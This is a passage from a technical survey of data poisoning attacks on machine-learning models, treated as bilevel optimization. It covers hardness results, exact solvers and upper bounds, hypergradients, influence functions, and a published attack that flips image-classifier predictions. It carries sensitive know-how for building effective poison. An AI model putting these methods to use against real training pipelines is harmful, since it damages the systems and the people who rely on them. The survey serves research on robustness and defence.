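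Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied this game with a continuous range of distances. They treat it as zero-sum and argue that it always has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, but has one in fixed choices only by rare coincidence. They tested a mixed strategy for the learner using an SVM on Spambase, with an attacker who controlled 20% of the training data. Choosing with equal probability among filters that removed 5.8%, 9.4% and 16.3% of the data gave 86.1% accuracy, more than any fixed filter they tried. Their model adds up the damage from individual points, whereas in the bilevel problem the damage depends on how the learner retrains on all of them together.

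Either side may also decide that taking part isn't worth the effort. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) studies this choice for vehicles that train a shared model. Attack and defence form an equilibrium if attacking is worthwhile even against a defended system and the defence prevents enough damage to justify the effort. If attacking is worthwhile only when there is no defence, but defending against an attack is still worthwhile, the best responses cycle, as they did with the filters.

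### When training has several solutions

So far, the follower has had one best response to each poisoned set. When several parameter vectors minimize the training loss, the optimistic and pessimistic conventions from the first section can disagree. If $S(D_p)$ is the set of minimizers, the two problems are

$$\max_{D_p \in \mathcal{F}} \; \max_{w \in S(D_p)} L(D_e, w) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{D_p \in \mathcal{F}} \; \min_{w \in S(D_p)} L(D_e, w).$$

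The names reflect the attacker's point of view, so for someone assessing the learner's risk, the optimistic value is the worst case.

The conventions can give different results for a model with one parameter and two kinds of input. The model predicts $w^2$ for inputs of kind A and $w$ for inputs of kind B. The only clean training example is of kind A with response 1, so $w=1$ and $w=-1$ both fit it exactly. The attacker can add one example of kind A with response 1 or −1. It measures damage on an example of kind B with response 1, where the loss is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$.

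| Added response | Training loss | Minimizers | Damage | Optimistic value | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(w^2-1)^2$ | $w=1$ and $w=-1$ | 0 or 2 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | $w^4+1$ | $w=0$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The optimistic attacker adds the response 1, and the pessimistic attacker adds −1. The optimistic choice copies the clean example, so the damage attributed to the attacker under this convention could have occurred without any attack.

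If the learner uses gradient descent with small steps, its starting value determines which solution it reaches. After the first poison, it reaches 1 from a positive $w$ and −1 from a negative $w$. If the starting value is equally likely to be positive or negative, the expected damage is 1, which differs from the value under either convention. An attacker who wants to maximize average damage would then choose the first poison, but one who knows that the learner starts from a positive value would choose the second.

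Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, say that Mei and Zhu's attacks use the optimistic convention, which they find reasonable because a learner that follows may have no hostile intent toward the attacker. In their own model the learner leads, and they use the pessimistic convention because an attacker choosing among equally good responses may well pick the one that hurts the learner most. But a learner without hostile intent won't necessarily help the attacker either. Arbel and Mairal (2022), in *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps*, point out that both conventions have the follower choose according to the leader's objective, which is often unavailable to a follower in machine learning. They instead use a selection map, a function that gives the solution training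 reaches from a particular starting point.

Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, and many different parameter settings can fit the data equally well. Some of these settings make identical predictions, so the choice between them doesn't affect the attacker. Others agree on the training data but differ on other inputs, so the choice can matter. Learners usually start from random parameters, so an attacker who knows the data and the training algorithm may still not know which model will result. The attacker can respond by averaging over several models while designing the poison. Lu and colleagues report that an earlier targeted attack did this.

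The damage can also jump when the training problem has several solutions. Suppose the attacker in the small example can add an input of kind B with response $y$, so that the training loss is $\tfrac12(w^2-1)^2 + \tfrac12(w-y)^2$. As $y$ passes from just above zero to just below it, the minimizer jumps from about 0.71 to about −0.71, and the damage from 0.04 to 1.46. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* warns that such jumps can occur even when the training loss is convex, unless it is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature stays above some positive value. An attacker who can move $y$ further from zero can also remove the ambiguity. At $y=-1$ the only minimizer is $w=-1$, and gradient descent with small enough steps reaches it from any starting point.

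An attacker's algorithm can make poisoned data look more effective than it will be against a newly trained model. Many bilevel methods use a warm start, which means they continue training the same model after each change to the data instead of resetting it each time (a cold start). In *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) showed how misleading a warm start can be by trying to condense MNIST into a single synthetic image. A linear classifier trained while the image was changing reached 90.8% accuracy, because its parameters retained information from earlier versions of the image. A new classifier trained only on the final image reached 12.9%.

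A poisoning attack could fail in the same way, since the victim trains only on the final poison. But in Lu and colleagues' MNIST experiments, poison designed with a warm start lowered the accuracy of a new model trained from scratch by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points more than poison designed with a cold start.

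## Computational hardness and exact solution of small cases

Experiments like Lu and colleagues' measure the damage done by particular poisoned sets, which may be less than the worst set of the same size would do. Finding that maximum damage requires solving the bilevel problem to global optimality, and complexity theory gives reason to doubt that any fast algorithm can do this for every bilevel problem. The clean loss can also have several local maxima as a function of the poison, even when the learner's own problem is as easy as ridge regression.

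### What the hardness theorems cover

Complexity theory deals with yes-or-no questions, such as whether any allowed poison raises the clean loss above a given value. A question is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". A question is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every question in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible. A question is NP-complete if it is both in NP and NP-hard.

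In 1985 Jeroslow proved that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear programs. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) reviews related results. Hansen, Jaumard and Savard showed in 1992 that the problem remains NP-hard when the leader and follower have exactly opposite objectives. Even checking whether a given point is a local optimum is NP-hard. The 2025 paper itself proves NP-completeness for problems in which the leader controls just one variable. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (Mehra and Hamm, 2019) cites Bard's 1991 result that the problem is NP-hard with a linear outer objective and a quadratic inner one, a case closer to regression with squared error.

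These theorems show that a broad class contains hard problems, but they don't establish that poisoning is hard, because poisoning problems have a special structure that may make them easier. For example, a follower with a linear objective needs constraints to have a meaningful optimum, whereas ridge regression is unconstrained.

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, prove hardness for one kind of poisoning. The attacker flips training labels so that a linear classifier can fit all the altered labels and give a chosen test point the label the attacker wants. Deciding whether fewer than a given number of flips are enough is NP-complete.

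The proof translates vertex cover, an NP-complete problem, into a poisoning problem. A vertex cover of a network is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every link. Each node gets its own feature and a training point with only that feature, labelled −1. Each link gets a training point labelled 1, which has the features of its two nodes plus an extra feature that all links share. The test point has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it classified as −1, so the extra feature needs a negative weight. A link's point can then stay positive only if at least one of its nodes has a positive weight, which requires flipping that node's label. Flipping the link's own label instead never reduces the number of flips needed. The smallest number of flips therefore equals the size of the smallest vertex cover, which is two for a triangle.

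The published argument does not account for the classifier's intercept. If every weight is 1 and the intercept is −2, all training points keep their labels and the test point is classified as negative without any flips. Adding an all-zero training point labelled 1, repeated more times than there are nodes, repairs the proof because it stops the intercept from being negative.

Gupta and colleagues solve small cases exactly, with one yes-or-no variable per label. For larger datasets, they split the data into parts, solve each part and add up the minimum numbers of flips. The total can't exceed the true minimum, because a classifier that works for the whole dataset also works for each part. On handwritten digits, they found that flipping two labels out of thousands was enough to make a linear classifier label a particular 0 as a 4. A learner that tolerates training errors might change its prediction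 after fewer flips than their minimum. The theorem concerns a targeted attack with discrete choices, so it doesn't establish how hard it is to find the best indiscriminate attack with continuous features.

Some bilevel problems are probably harder than anything in NP. In *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024) prove that problems with polynomial objectives of degree at most five are hard for $\Sigma_2^p$. This class is one level above NP and contains questions of the form "is there an $x$ such that every $y$ has a certain property?" An attacker faces such a question when training is nonconvex. To show that a poison does a certain amount of damage, the attacker must show that the damaged model fits the mixed data at least as well as every other model, and there may be no quick way to check this. If training is strongly convex, a zero gradient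 is enough to show it, so anyone can check a claimed attack by retraining. This puts the attacker's question in NP, apart from issues of numerical precision. *Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems* (2020) points out that linear bilevel problems are also in NP, so although they are hard, they are not $\Sigma_2^p$-hard under the usual assumptions.

This difference affects which exact methods are possible. According to *An Exact Algorithm for Mixed-Integer Bilevel Stochastic Problem* (2026), a $\Sigma_2^p$-hard problem can't have a compact reformulation as a single-level mixed-integer linear program unless NP = $\Sigma_2^p$. This applies to bilevel linear programs with integer variables, which *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* (2026) shows are $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Poisoning a convex learner does have a compact single-level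 form, though a nonlinear one, because the learner's optimality conditions can replace the training problem. This holds even if some of the attacker's variables are integers.

An attacker might settle for a point where the hypergradient is close to zero. Chen, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization*, prove that finding even such a point can be intractable for a broad class of gradient methods when the inner problem is convex but not strongly convex. In their example, the follower's parameters form a chain, and each gradient evaluation reveals at most one more link. The leader's objective depends only on the far half of the chain. If the chain is long enough for the number of steps allowed, the leader's computed gradient is always zero and the leader stays at the starting point. But the follower's problem in this example doesn't depend on the leader's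 choice, so the example can't represent poisoning, where the attacker acts only through training.

Bilevel problems are more tractable when the inner problem is strongly convex. Chen and colleagues show that a gradient method can then reduce the hypergradient to size $\delta$ in about $1/\delta^2$ gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their proof also covers some nonconvex problems where a small training gradient guarantees a nearly minimal training loss. *Lower Complexity Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles* (2025) proves that bilevel problems are harder for gradient methods than single-level or minimax problems, even when the inner problem is strongly convex.

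This hardness does not protect a learner, because an attacker can do harm without finding the best possible poison. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) proves that polynomial-time poisoning attacks can greatly amplify an initially small chance of error.

### Local maxima with a convex learner

The first section showed that an attacker who adds the point $(x,-1)$ to the one-parameter regression can get stuck at a poor local maximum. With $w^* = (5-x)/(5+x^2)$ and $x$ now between −3 and 3, the clean loss is

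$$2.5\,(w^*-1)^2 = 2.5\left(\frac{x(x+1)}{5+x^2}\right)^2.$$

The training loss has curvature $5+x^2$, which is at least 5, so training is strongly convex for every poison. The attacker's objective still has three local maxima, and gradient ascent with small steps reaches a different one depending on where it starts:

| Starting point | Where ascent ends | Clean loss there |
|---|---|---|
| between −3 and −1 | $x=-3$ | 0.459 |
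| between −1 and 0 | $x\approx-0.48$ | 0.006 |
| between 0 and 3 | $x=3$ | 1.837 |

An attacker who starts at $x=-2$ does a quarter of the damage possible at $x=3$. One who starts near $-0.5$ ends up with an almost harmless poison where the hypergradient is zero, so a guarantee that the hypergradient is small doesn't ensure a strong attack. A random starting point leads to the best poison half the time, and five random starts find it 97% of the time. Restarts are less reliable with many features, because there may be too many local maxima to sample.

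The cause is the same as in Mei and Zhu's attacks. The optimality condition, here $(5+x^2)w = 5-x$, multiplies the poison $x$ by the parameter $w$. The pairs $(x,w)$ that satisfy it lie on a curve, and the midpoint of any two usually violates it.

### Branch and bound

Like Mei and Zhu's attacks, an exact method starts by replacing training with its optimality condition. Mehra and Hamm note that the resulting problem is equivalent to the original if training is convex with a unique solution and the attacker faces no constraints involving the trained model. For a neural network, models that training may never reach would also satisfy the condition.

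A branch-and-bound solver divides the variables' ranges into pieces and computes an upper limit on the damage in each piece. The primal bound is the damage done by the most harmful poison found so far, so the attacker can achieve it. The solver discards every piece whose upper limit is below the primal bound. The highest limit among the remaining pieces is the dual bound, which no attack can exceed. If the two bounds meet, the solver has proved that its poison is optimal.

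For an interval of $x$ in the example, a crude upper limit comes from combining the largest possible $|x|$ and $|x+1|$ with the smallest possible $5+x^2$. Over the whole range, this gives $2.5 \times (3 \times 4/5)^2 = 14.4$. Suppose the solver has already tried $x=3$ and has a primal bound of 1.837. Splitting the range into four gives these limits:

| Interval for $x$ | Upper limit on clean loss |
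|---|---|
| −3 to −1.5 | 1.71 |
| −1.5 to 0 | 0.23 |
| 0 to 1.5 | 1.41 |
| 1.5 to 3 | 6.85 |

Only the last interval could contain a better poison, so the solver discards the others, including both inferior local maxima. Halving the last interval lowers the dual bound from 6.85 to 3.56, and the bound approaches 1.837 with further splitting.

A strong attack can't provide this kind of guarantee, because it shows only that the damage can be at least a certain amount, not that no stronger attack exists. A defender who ran gradient ascent from $x=-2$ would estimate the worst case as 0.459, which is too low by a factor of four. The dual bound of 3.56 is too high by a factor of nearly two, but it holds for every $x$ the attacker could choose, and it would still hold if the solver stopped at that bound. Like any result about the bilevel problem, it applies only to the learner, feasible set and loss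 in the formulation.

The method needs a finite range for every variable. The feasible set gives the ranges for the poison, but the ranges for the model's parameters have to be derived separately. The method can also need an enormous number of pieces, since halving the range of each of 20 variables produces about a million.

### Linear and ridge regression

Şuvak, Anjos and colleagues (2021), in *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization*, replaced the regression learner's training problem with its optimality conditions and gave the resulting problem to a commercial solver. They optimized the poisoned points either all at once or in batches, adding each finished batch to the training data before starting the next. They optimized the numerical features and kept the categorical ones fixed. The solver found locally optimal attacks, which nearly always did more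 damage than an earlier gradient attack.

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues aimed to optimize the categories too, using a binary variable for each category to indicate whether the point belongs to it. The ridge regression's optimality conditions then contain products of up to three variables, two from the poison and one from the model. To give a solver finite ranges, they derived limits on how far the poison could move the coefficients. Their formula evaluates $\sigma/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$ at one singular value $\sigma$ of the clean data matrix, which measures the data's spread in one direction. This expression is largest at $\sigma=\sqrt{\lambda}$, so the formula can give a limit so small that it excludes the best attack. Using the maximum, $1/(2\sqrt{\lambda})$, would avoid this problem.

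The commercial solver Gurobi found optimal solutions only for toy problems with one poisoned point and at most two features of each type. With up to three points, it was slow to improve on its first solutions, which were no better than those from a local search over the numerical features. On datasets of the size that Şuvak and colleagues had attacked, it never got past the initial linear relaxation.

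Guedes-Ayala and colleagues therefore used a heuristic for the larger problems. It optimizes the numerical features in batches, with all the other poisoned points already in the training data. It then switches each point to the categories with the largest or smallest coefficients if this increases the error, and optimizes the numerical features again. On house-price data with 35 numerical and 19 categorical features, the heuristic produced 5–9% more training error than the method of Şuvak and colleagues. With the regularization weight set to 0.1, the average gain was between 22% and 36%, depending on the budget. The earlier attacks were well short of optimal in that setting, and the new ones may be too. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues say they don't know how close their attacks are to optimal.

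### Upper bounds for logistic regression

The attacks on logistic regression in the first section lowered accuracy by up to 0.29, but they came from a local solver, so stronger attacks may exist. Costa and colleagues also computed upper bounds, after rewriting the problem so that its only nonconvex terms were simple products.

For an example with label $y$ equal to 0 or 1, let $s = 1-2y$ and $\theta = s\,w^\top x$, which is positive when the model is wrong. The logistic loss is $\varphi(\theta)=\log(1+e^\theta)$, and the condition for a zero training gradient is

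$$\sum_i s_i\,\varphi'(\theta_i)\,x_i + 2\lambda w = 0,$$

where the sum includes both clean and poisoned points. The derivative $\varphi'$ is an S-shaped curve, neither convex nor concave. Costa and colleagues replace each $\varphi'(\theta_i)$ with a new variable $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1. To force $\alpha_i$ to take the right value, they use Fenchel's inequality:

$$\varphi(\theta)+\varphi^*(\alpha)-\alpha\theta \ge 0, \qquad \varphi^*(\alpha)=\alpha\log\alpha+(1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha).$$

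The left side, called the Fenchel gap, is zero only if $\alpha=\varphi'(\theta)$. At $\theta=0$, for example, it is 0 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.19 for $\alpha=0.8$. Since no gap can be negative, requiring their sum to be at most zero makes every gap zero. The products $\alpha_i\theta_i$ would make this constraint nonconvex, but multiplying the gradient condition by $w$ shows that they add up to $-2\lambda\|w\|^2$. The constraint becomes

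$$\sum_i \left[\varphi(\theta_i)+\varphi^*(\alpha_i)\right] + 2\lambda\|w\|^2 \le 0,$$

which is convex. The same substitutions turn the clean loss into a concave function, which is convenient for maximization.

The gradient condition still multiplies each poisoned point's features $x_k$ by $\alpha_k$. Costa and colleagues remove this product by introducing $h_k=\alpha_k x_k$, which makes the condition linear. The requirement that features lie between 0 and 1 becomes $0\le h_k\le\alpha_k$, and dividing $h_k$ by $\alpha_k$ recovers the poison. The definition of $\theta_k$ for a poisoned point turns into

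$$\alpha_k\theta_k = s_k\,w^\top h_k.$$

The only remaining nonconvex terms are the bilinear ones in this equation, each a product of two variables. A 5% budget on Spambase allows 69 poisoned points with 57 features each, which gives about 4,000 such products.

The solver replaces each product with linear inequalities based on the ranges of its two factors. If both factors range from 0 to 1 and both equal ½, the inequalities allow any product from 0 to ½, although the true value is ¼. Splitting one factor's range at ½ removes the error at that point, so narrower ranges give better bounds. Regularization limits the size of $w$, and Costa and colleagues solved extra convex problems to narrow the ranges further. This worked well for the coefficients and the clean points, but the range of $\alpha_k$ for poisoned points stayed essentially 0 to 1. The remaining products all involve poisoned points,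 so the extra work barely improved the new formulation's dual bounds.

Costa and colleagues ran the solver SCIP on one split of each of their eight datasets, at budgets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. They tested the new formulation and the direct one, each with and without the narrower ranges, in 128 runs. SCIP reached the 3,600-second limit in every run without proving that its attack was optimal.

The direct formulation's dual bounds never beat a formula that requires no search. The formula relies on the fact that a trained model can't fit the mixed data worse than a model with all its parameters at zero. It left gaps of 4.2% to 227% between the upper bound and the best loss found, measured as a share of that loss. The new formulation improved on the formula in all 32 combinations of dataset and budget, with gaps of 4.2% to 78.3%. The table gives the highest clean loss and the lowest dual bound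 from any run on four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Loss found, $\varepsilon$ = 5% | Upper bound | Gap | Loss found, $\varepsilon$ = 20% | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 45.6 | 73.8 | 62% | 78.8 | 134.1 | 70% |
| Banknote | 210.0 | 248.6 | 18% | 268.1 | 337.1 | 26% |
| Spambase | 913.0 | 967.4 | 6% | 998.7 | 1,122.1 | 12% |
| Smarket | 262.0 | 272.9 | 4% | 267.9 | 311.8 | 16% |

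The solver can't handle logarithms of values too close to zero, so Costa and colleagues kept each $\alpha$ at least $10^{-8}$ away from 0 and 1. Strictly speaking, the new formulation's bounds apply to this slightly restricted problem.

A small gap also doesn't always mean the solver did well. On Smarket, a model that assigns every example a probability of one half has a loss of 260 on the 375 training examples. The loss under the best attack at a 5% budget is hardly any worse, and the formula alone gives a gap of 4.2%.

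Even a valid bound on the loss may guarantee little about accuracy. On Biopsy, the worst attack with a 5% budget produces a clean loss between 45.6 and 73.8. Each misclassified example adds at least $\log 2$, or 0.693, to the loss, so the upper bound implies that at most 106 of the 205 clean training examples are misclassified. This guarantees an accuracy of only 48% on those examples, whereas the attacks found by the local solver lowered test accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points.

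## Implicit differentiation and influence functions

Exact solvers could not solve the poisoning problem within an hour even for logistic regression, so most attackers use the hypergradient to look for local improvements. Implicit differentiation obtains the hypergradient from the trained model's optimality condition, without a formula for the trained parameters or a record of the training steps.

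### Deriving the hypergradient

Write $F(w) = L(D_e, w)$ for the outer objective, and let $z$ stand for whatever the attacker can vary in one poisoned example. For every value of $z$, the trained parameters $w^*(z)$ make the gradient of the training loss zero:

$$\nabla_w L(D_c, w^*(z)) + \nabla_w \ell(w^*(z); z) = 0,$$

where $L$ includes any regularization. The left side stays at zero as $z$ varies, so its derivative with respect to $z$ is also zero. A change in $z$ affects the left side directly, through the poison's own loss, and indirectly, because the parameters move. The two effects must cancel:

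$$H\,\frac{dw^*}{dz} + \nabla_z\nabla_w \ell(w^*; z) = 0.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss on the mixed data. The other term is a mixed second derivative, taken once with respect to the parameters and once with respect to the poison. Solving for $dw^*/dz$ and applying the chain rule to $F(w^*(z))$ gives the hypergradient:

$$\frac{dw^*}{dz} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_z\nabla_w \ell(w^*; z), \qquad \frac{dF}{dz} = -\nabla F(w^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_z\nabla_w \ell(w^*; z).$$

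The outer gradient $\nabla F$ shows which parameter changes do damage. The inverse Hessian shows how far the parameters move in each direction under a given perturbation. If the training data tightly constrain some combination of parameters, the curvature in that direction is high and the poison has little effect on that combination.

In the one-parameter regression with the poison $(1,-1)$, training gives $w^* = 2/3$. The outer gradient is $5(w^*-1) = -5/3$ and the Hessian is 6. The poison's own gradient is $x(xw-y)$, so its mixed derivative is $-x = -1$ for the label and $2xw-y = 7/3$ for the feature. The hypergradient is therefore

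$$\frac{dF}{dy} = -\frac{(-5/3)(-1)}{6} = -0.278, \qquad \frac{dF}{dx} = -\frac{(-5/3)(7/3)}{6} = 0.648.$$

The second figure matches the total derivative found earlier from the formula for $w^*$. The same formula confirms the first figure, because $w^*$ rises by $1/6$ per unit of label, and multiplying by $-5/3$ gives $-0.278$. The attacker can therefore do more damage by lowering the label as well as raising the feature. Raising the feature to 1.1 increases the clean loss by 0.068, close to the derivative's estimate of 0.065.

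The derivation assumes that the loss has continuous second derivatives, that $H$ is invertible and that training has reached a point where the gradient is zero. By the implicit function theorem, $w^*$ is then a smooth function of $z$ near the current poison. Regularized logistic regression meets the first two conditions, but whether the third holds depends on the learner. Suppose the learner in the example starts at $w=0$ and takes a single gradient step of size 0.1, which ends at $w = 0.1(5+xy) = 0.4$. The true slope of the clean loss in $x$ is then 0.3, but the implicit formula evaluated at $w=0.4$ gives 0.9. Unrolling, which differentiates the training steps, would give the correct slope of 0.3.

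### Support vector machines

Biggio and colleagues differentiated an SVM's KKT conditions rather than a zero-gradient condition, because the SVM's loss has a corner. The KKT conditions give each training point a multiplier $\alpha_i$ between 0 and a constant $C$. Points well clear of the boundary on the correct side have $\alpha_i = 0$ and don't affect the model. Points that violate the margin have $\alpha_i = C$. Points exactly on the margin have multipliers in between.

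If the poisoned point moves slightly, only the intercept $b$ and the multipliers of the margin points adjust, in such a way that those points stay on the margin. This gives a linear system:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & y_s^\top \\ y_s & Q_{ss} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} db/dz \\ d\alpha_s/dz \end{bmatrix} = -\begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ dQ_{sc}/dz \end{bmatrix} \alpha_c.$$

The subscript $s$ refers to the margin points and $c$ to the poisoned point. $Q$ holds the inner products between pairs of points, multiplied by their labels. The matrix on the left takes the place of the Hessian above. The right side has $\alpha_c$ as a factor, so if the poisoned point's multiplier is zero, the derivative is also zero and the attack stalls. Biggio and colleagues therefore advise against starting too close to the boundary of the class whose label the poisoned point has.

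The derivative is valid only while every point keeps its status. For example, an SVM with one parameter, no intercept and $C=1$, trained on a single point $x>0$ with label 1, minimizes $\tfrac12w^2 + \max(0, 1-xw)$. For $x<1$ the point violates the margin and $w=x$. For $x>1$ it lies on the margin and $w=1/x$. As $x$ passes 1, the slope of $w$ jumps from 1 to −1, so a derivative computed on one side has the wrong sign on the other. Biggio and colleagues kept their steps small because they found it hard to tell how large a step they could take without changing any point's status.

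For the SVM, Mei and Zhu used a simpler formula that treats the multipliers as constants when differentiating $w$. In the example, the multiplier for $x>1$ is $1/x^2$. Holding it fixed gives a slope of $1/x^2$, but the true slope is $-1/x^2$ because the multiplier falls as $x$ increases. Their formula therefore isn't the exact hypergradient for points on the margin, although the attack still moved the SVM toward its target.

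### Avoiding the inverse

A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. For a network with a million parameters, the matrix alone would fill four terabytes at four bytes per entry. But the hypergradient needs only the product of the inverse with one vector. The attacker solves

$$Hv = \nabla F(w^*)$$

for $v$, then differentiates the single number $-v^\top\nabla_w\ell(w^*;z)$ with respect to $z$, holding $v$ and $w^*$ fixed. The same $v$ serves every poisoned point. For the image of 28 by 28 pixels in the first section, one training run and one linear solve replace 785 training runs.

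The solvers need only the product of $H$ with a vector $u$, so they never form $H$ itself. This product is the gradient of the scalar $u^\top\nabla_w L$ and takes about as long to compute as an ordinary gradient. Koh and Liang (2017) describe two such solvers in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. One of them, conjugate gradient, solves the linear system by minimizing $\tfrac12v^\top Hv - v^\top\nabla F$, choosing search directions so that later steps don't undo earlier ones. It would need $p$ steps for an exact answer in exact arithmetic, but far fewer often suffice. Each step goes through the whole training set.

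The Neumann series is the matrix version of the geometric series $1/h = 1 + (1-h) + (1-h)^2 + \dots$, which converges when $h$ is between 0 and 2. With a scaling factor $\eta$ small enough to meet that condition, the solver starts from $v_0=0$ and repeats

$$v_{j+1} = \eta\,\nabla F + (I - \eta H)\,v_j.$$

In the running example with $\eta=0.1$, this produces −0.167, −0.233 and −0.260, which converge to −0.278. Each step removes 60% of the remaining error. In a direction with curvature 0.06 instead of 6, each step would remove only 0.6%. Stopping the series early therefore understates the response in flat directions, where poison can move the parameters furthest.

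Koh and Liang computed the series faster by replacing $H$ at each step with the Hessian of one randomly chosen training example. They tested this on logistic regression with 55,000 digit images and 7,840 parameters. Averaging ten runs of 5,000 steps gave accurate results, even though it used fewer samples than there were images.

### Influence functions

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to measure how much a fitted model depends on single observations. They follow from the same derivation if the variable is a point's weight and not its contents. Train on $L(D_c, w) + \epsilon\,\ell(w; z)$, where $\epsilon$ is the weight on the extra point $z$. The mixed derivative becomes the point's gradient, and at $\epsilon=0$ the model is the clean one, $w_c$, with the clean Hessian $H_c$:

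$$\left.\frac{dw^*}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H_c^{-1}\,\nabla_w\ell(w_c; z).$$

Adding the point in full raises $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1, so the estimated poisoned model is $w_c - H_c^{-1}\nabla_w\ell(w_c;z)$. An attacker can score any number of candidate points this way after training only once.

In the running example, the poison $(1,-1)$ has gradient 2 at $w_c=1$, and the clean Hessian is 5. The influence estimate is therefore $1 - 2/5 = 0.6$, whereas retraining gives 0.667. They differ because the estimate leaves out the curvature that the poison adds. The calculation in the first section was one step of Newton's method with the mixed data's Hessian, which includes that curvature, so it gave the exact answer, $1 - 2/6$.

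The error is much larger for strong poison. For $(3,-1)$, the most damaging point in the previous section, influence functions predict $w=-1.4$ and a clean loss of 14.4, but the true values are 0.143 and 1.84. An indiscriminate attacker who measures damage by the loss on the clean training data also gets a first-order estimate of zero for every possible poison, because the clean model minimizes that loss (apart from any regularization) and the outer gradient is zero there. The attacker must instead evaluate the loss at the estimated parameters, as in the figures above, use separate validation data, or compute the hypergradient at a model that is already poisoned.

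In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) derived the size of these errors for logistic regression with $d$ normally distributed features and $n$ examples. They assumed that $k$ examples are removed and that $k$ and $d$ are both much smaller than $\sqrt n$. Up to logarithmic factors, the Newton step's average error grows like $kd/n^2$. When $k$ is much smaller than $d$, the influence function's error is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/k}$. However, the Newton step requires a new Hessian for each set of removed examples, while influence functions reuse one.

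Influence functions can also be inaccurate when the loss has corners. The hinge loss of an SVM has no curvature away from its corner, so only the regularization term contributes to the Hessian. Koh and Liang found that influence functions then greatly overestimated the effect of removing a training point. When they used a slightly rounded hinge for the influence calculation only, the correlation between predicted and actual changes rose to 0.95.

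### An attack on a frozen network

Koh and Liang also used the method as an attack. They froze all but the top layer of Inception v3, an image-recognition network, and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish on 900 images of each. Training the top layer alone is logistic regression on the network's features, so the inner problem is convex. Computing the derivative with respect to the pixels still requires backpropagating through the whole network.

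The clean model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of those 591 separately, Koh and Liang altered training images to raise the loss on that image. They moved each pixel a small step in the direction given by the sign of the hypergradient, retrained the top layer and repeated this up to 100 times. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped 335 of the predictions, or 57%. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. In another test, altering a single training image flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 pictures of the same dog.

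The altered images looked identical to the originals, which no earlier training-set attack on an accurate neural network had achieved as far as Koh and Liang knew. Koh and Liang required each altered image to match the original after rounding to 8 bits, so saving it as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the changes. An attacker who could submit only such files therefore couldn't deliver them. The images also moved in the network's feature space by about the typical distance from a training image to the centre of its class, so a defender who inspected features might notice them.

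Koh and Liang point out that their attack is mathematically equivalent to the attacks by Biggio and colleagues and by Mei and Zhu. Its success is evidence that targeted attacks can work on a convex layer trained on few examples, and Koh and Liang expected larger training sets to be harder to attack.

### Where the estimates fail

When the whole network is trained, the formula's conditions no longer hold. The loss isn't convex, training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero, and the Hessian may be singular or have negative eigenvalues. A common remedy is damping, which adds a positive number $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue.

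Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of removing training points and retraining. On a tiny network for classifying irises, where they could compute the Hessian exactly, the rank correlation was 0.97 with regularization and 0.51 without it. On handwritten digits, for the test image with the highest loss, it was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. On ImageNet, it was below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

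The ImageNet result is partly due to a poor standard of comparison. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68, a change that could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traced the mismatch to five causes. Three concern what the estimate is compared with: a new model trains from scratch instead of continuing from the old one, damping holds the parameters near their old values, and further training changes a model that had not converged. The other two are actual errors, from the linear approximation and the linear solver. In the paper's experiments, the first three causes accounted for most of the gap.

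They then wrote down a problem that influence functions do solve well, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For an added point with weight $\epsilon$ it is

$$\arg\min_w \; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(f(w,x_i),\, f(w_s,x_i)\big) + \epsilon\,\ell(w;z) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w-w_s\|^2,$$

where $w_s$ is the model as training left it, $f$ is the network's output and $D_i$ measures how far the output on example $i$ has moved. For the squared-error loss used in the running example, $D_i$ is half the squared difference. The model responds to the new point while keeping its old predictions and parameters as far as it can. By construction, $w_s$ is optimal when $\epsilon=0$, even if training stopped early. In the linear approximation, the Hessian gives way to a damped Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the curvature of the network itself and has no negative eigenvalues.

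Bae and colleagues removed random training examples one at a time and correlated the influence estimates of the change in test loss with three references. These are the results on handwritten digits:

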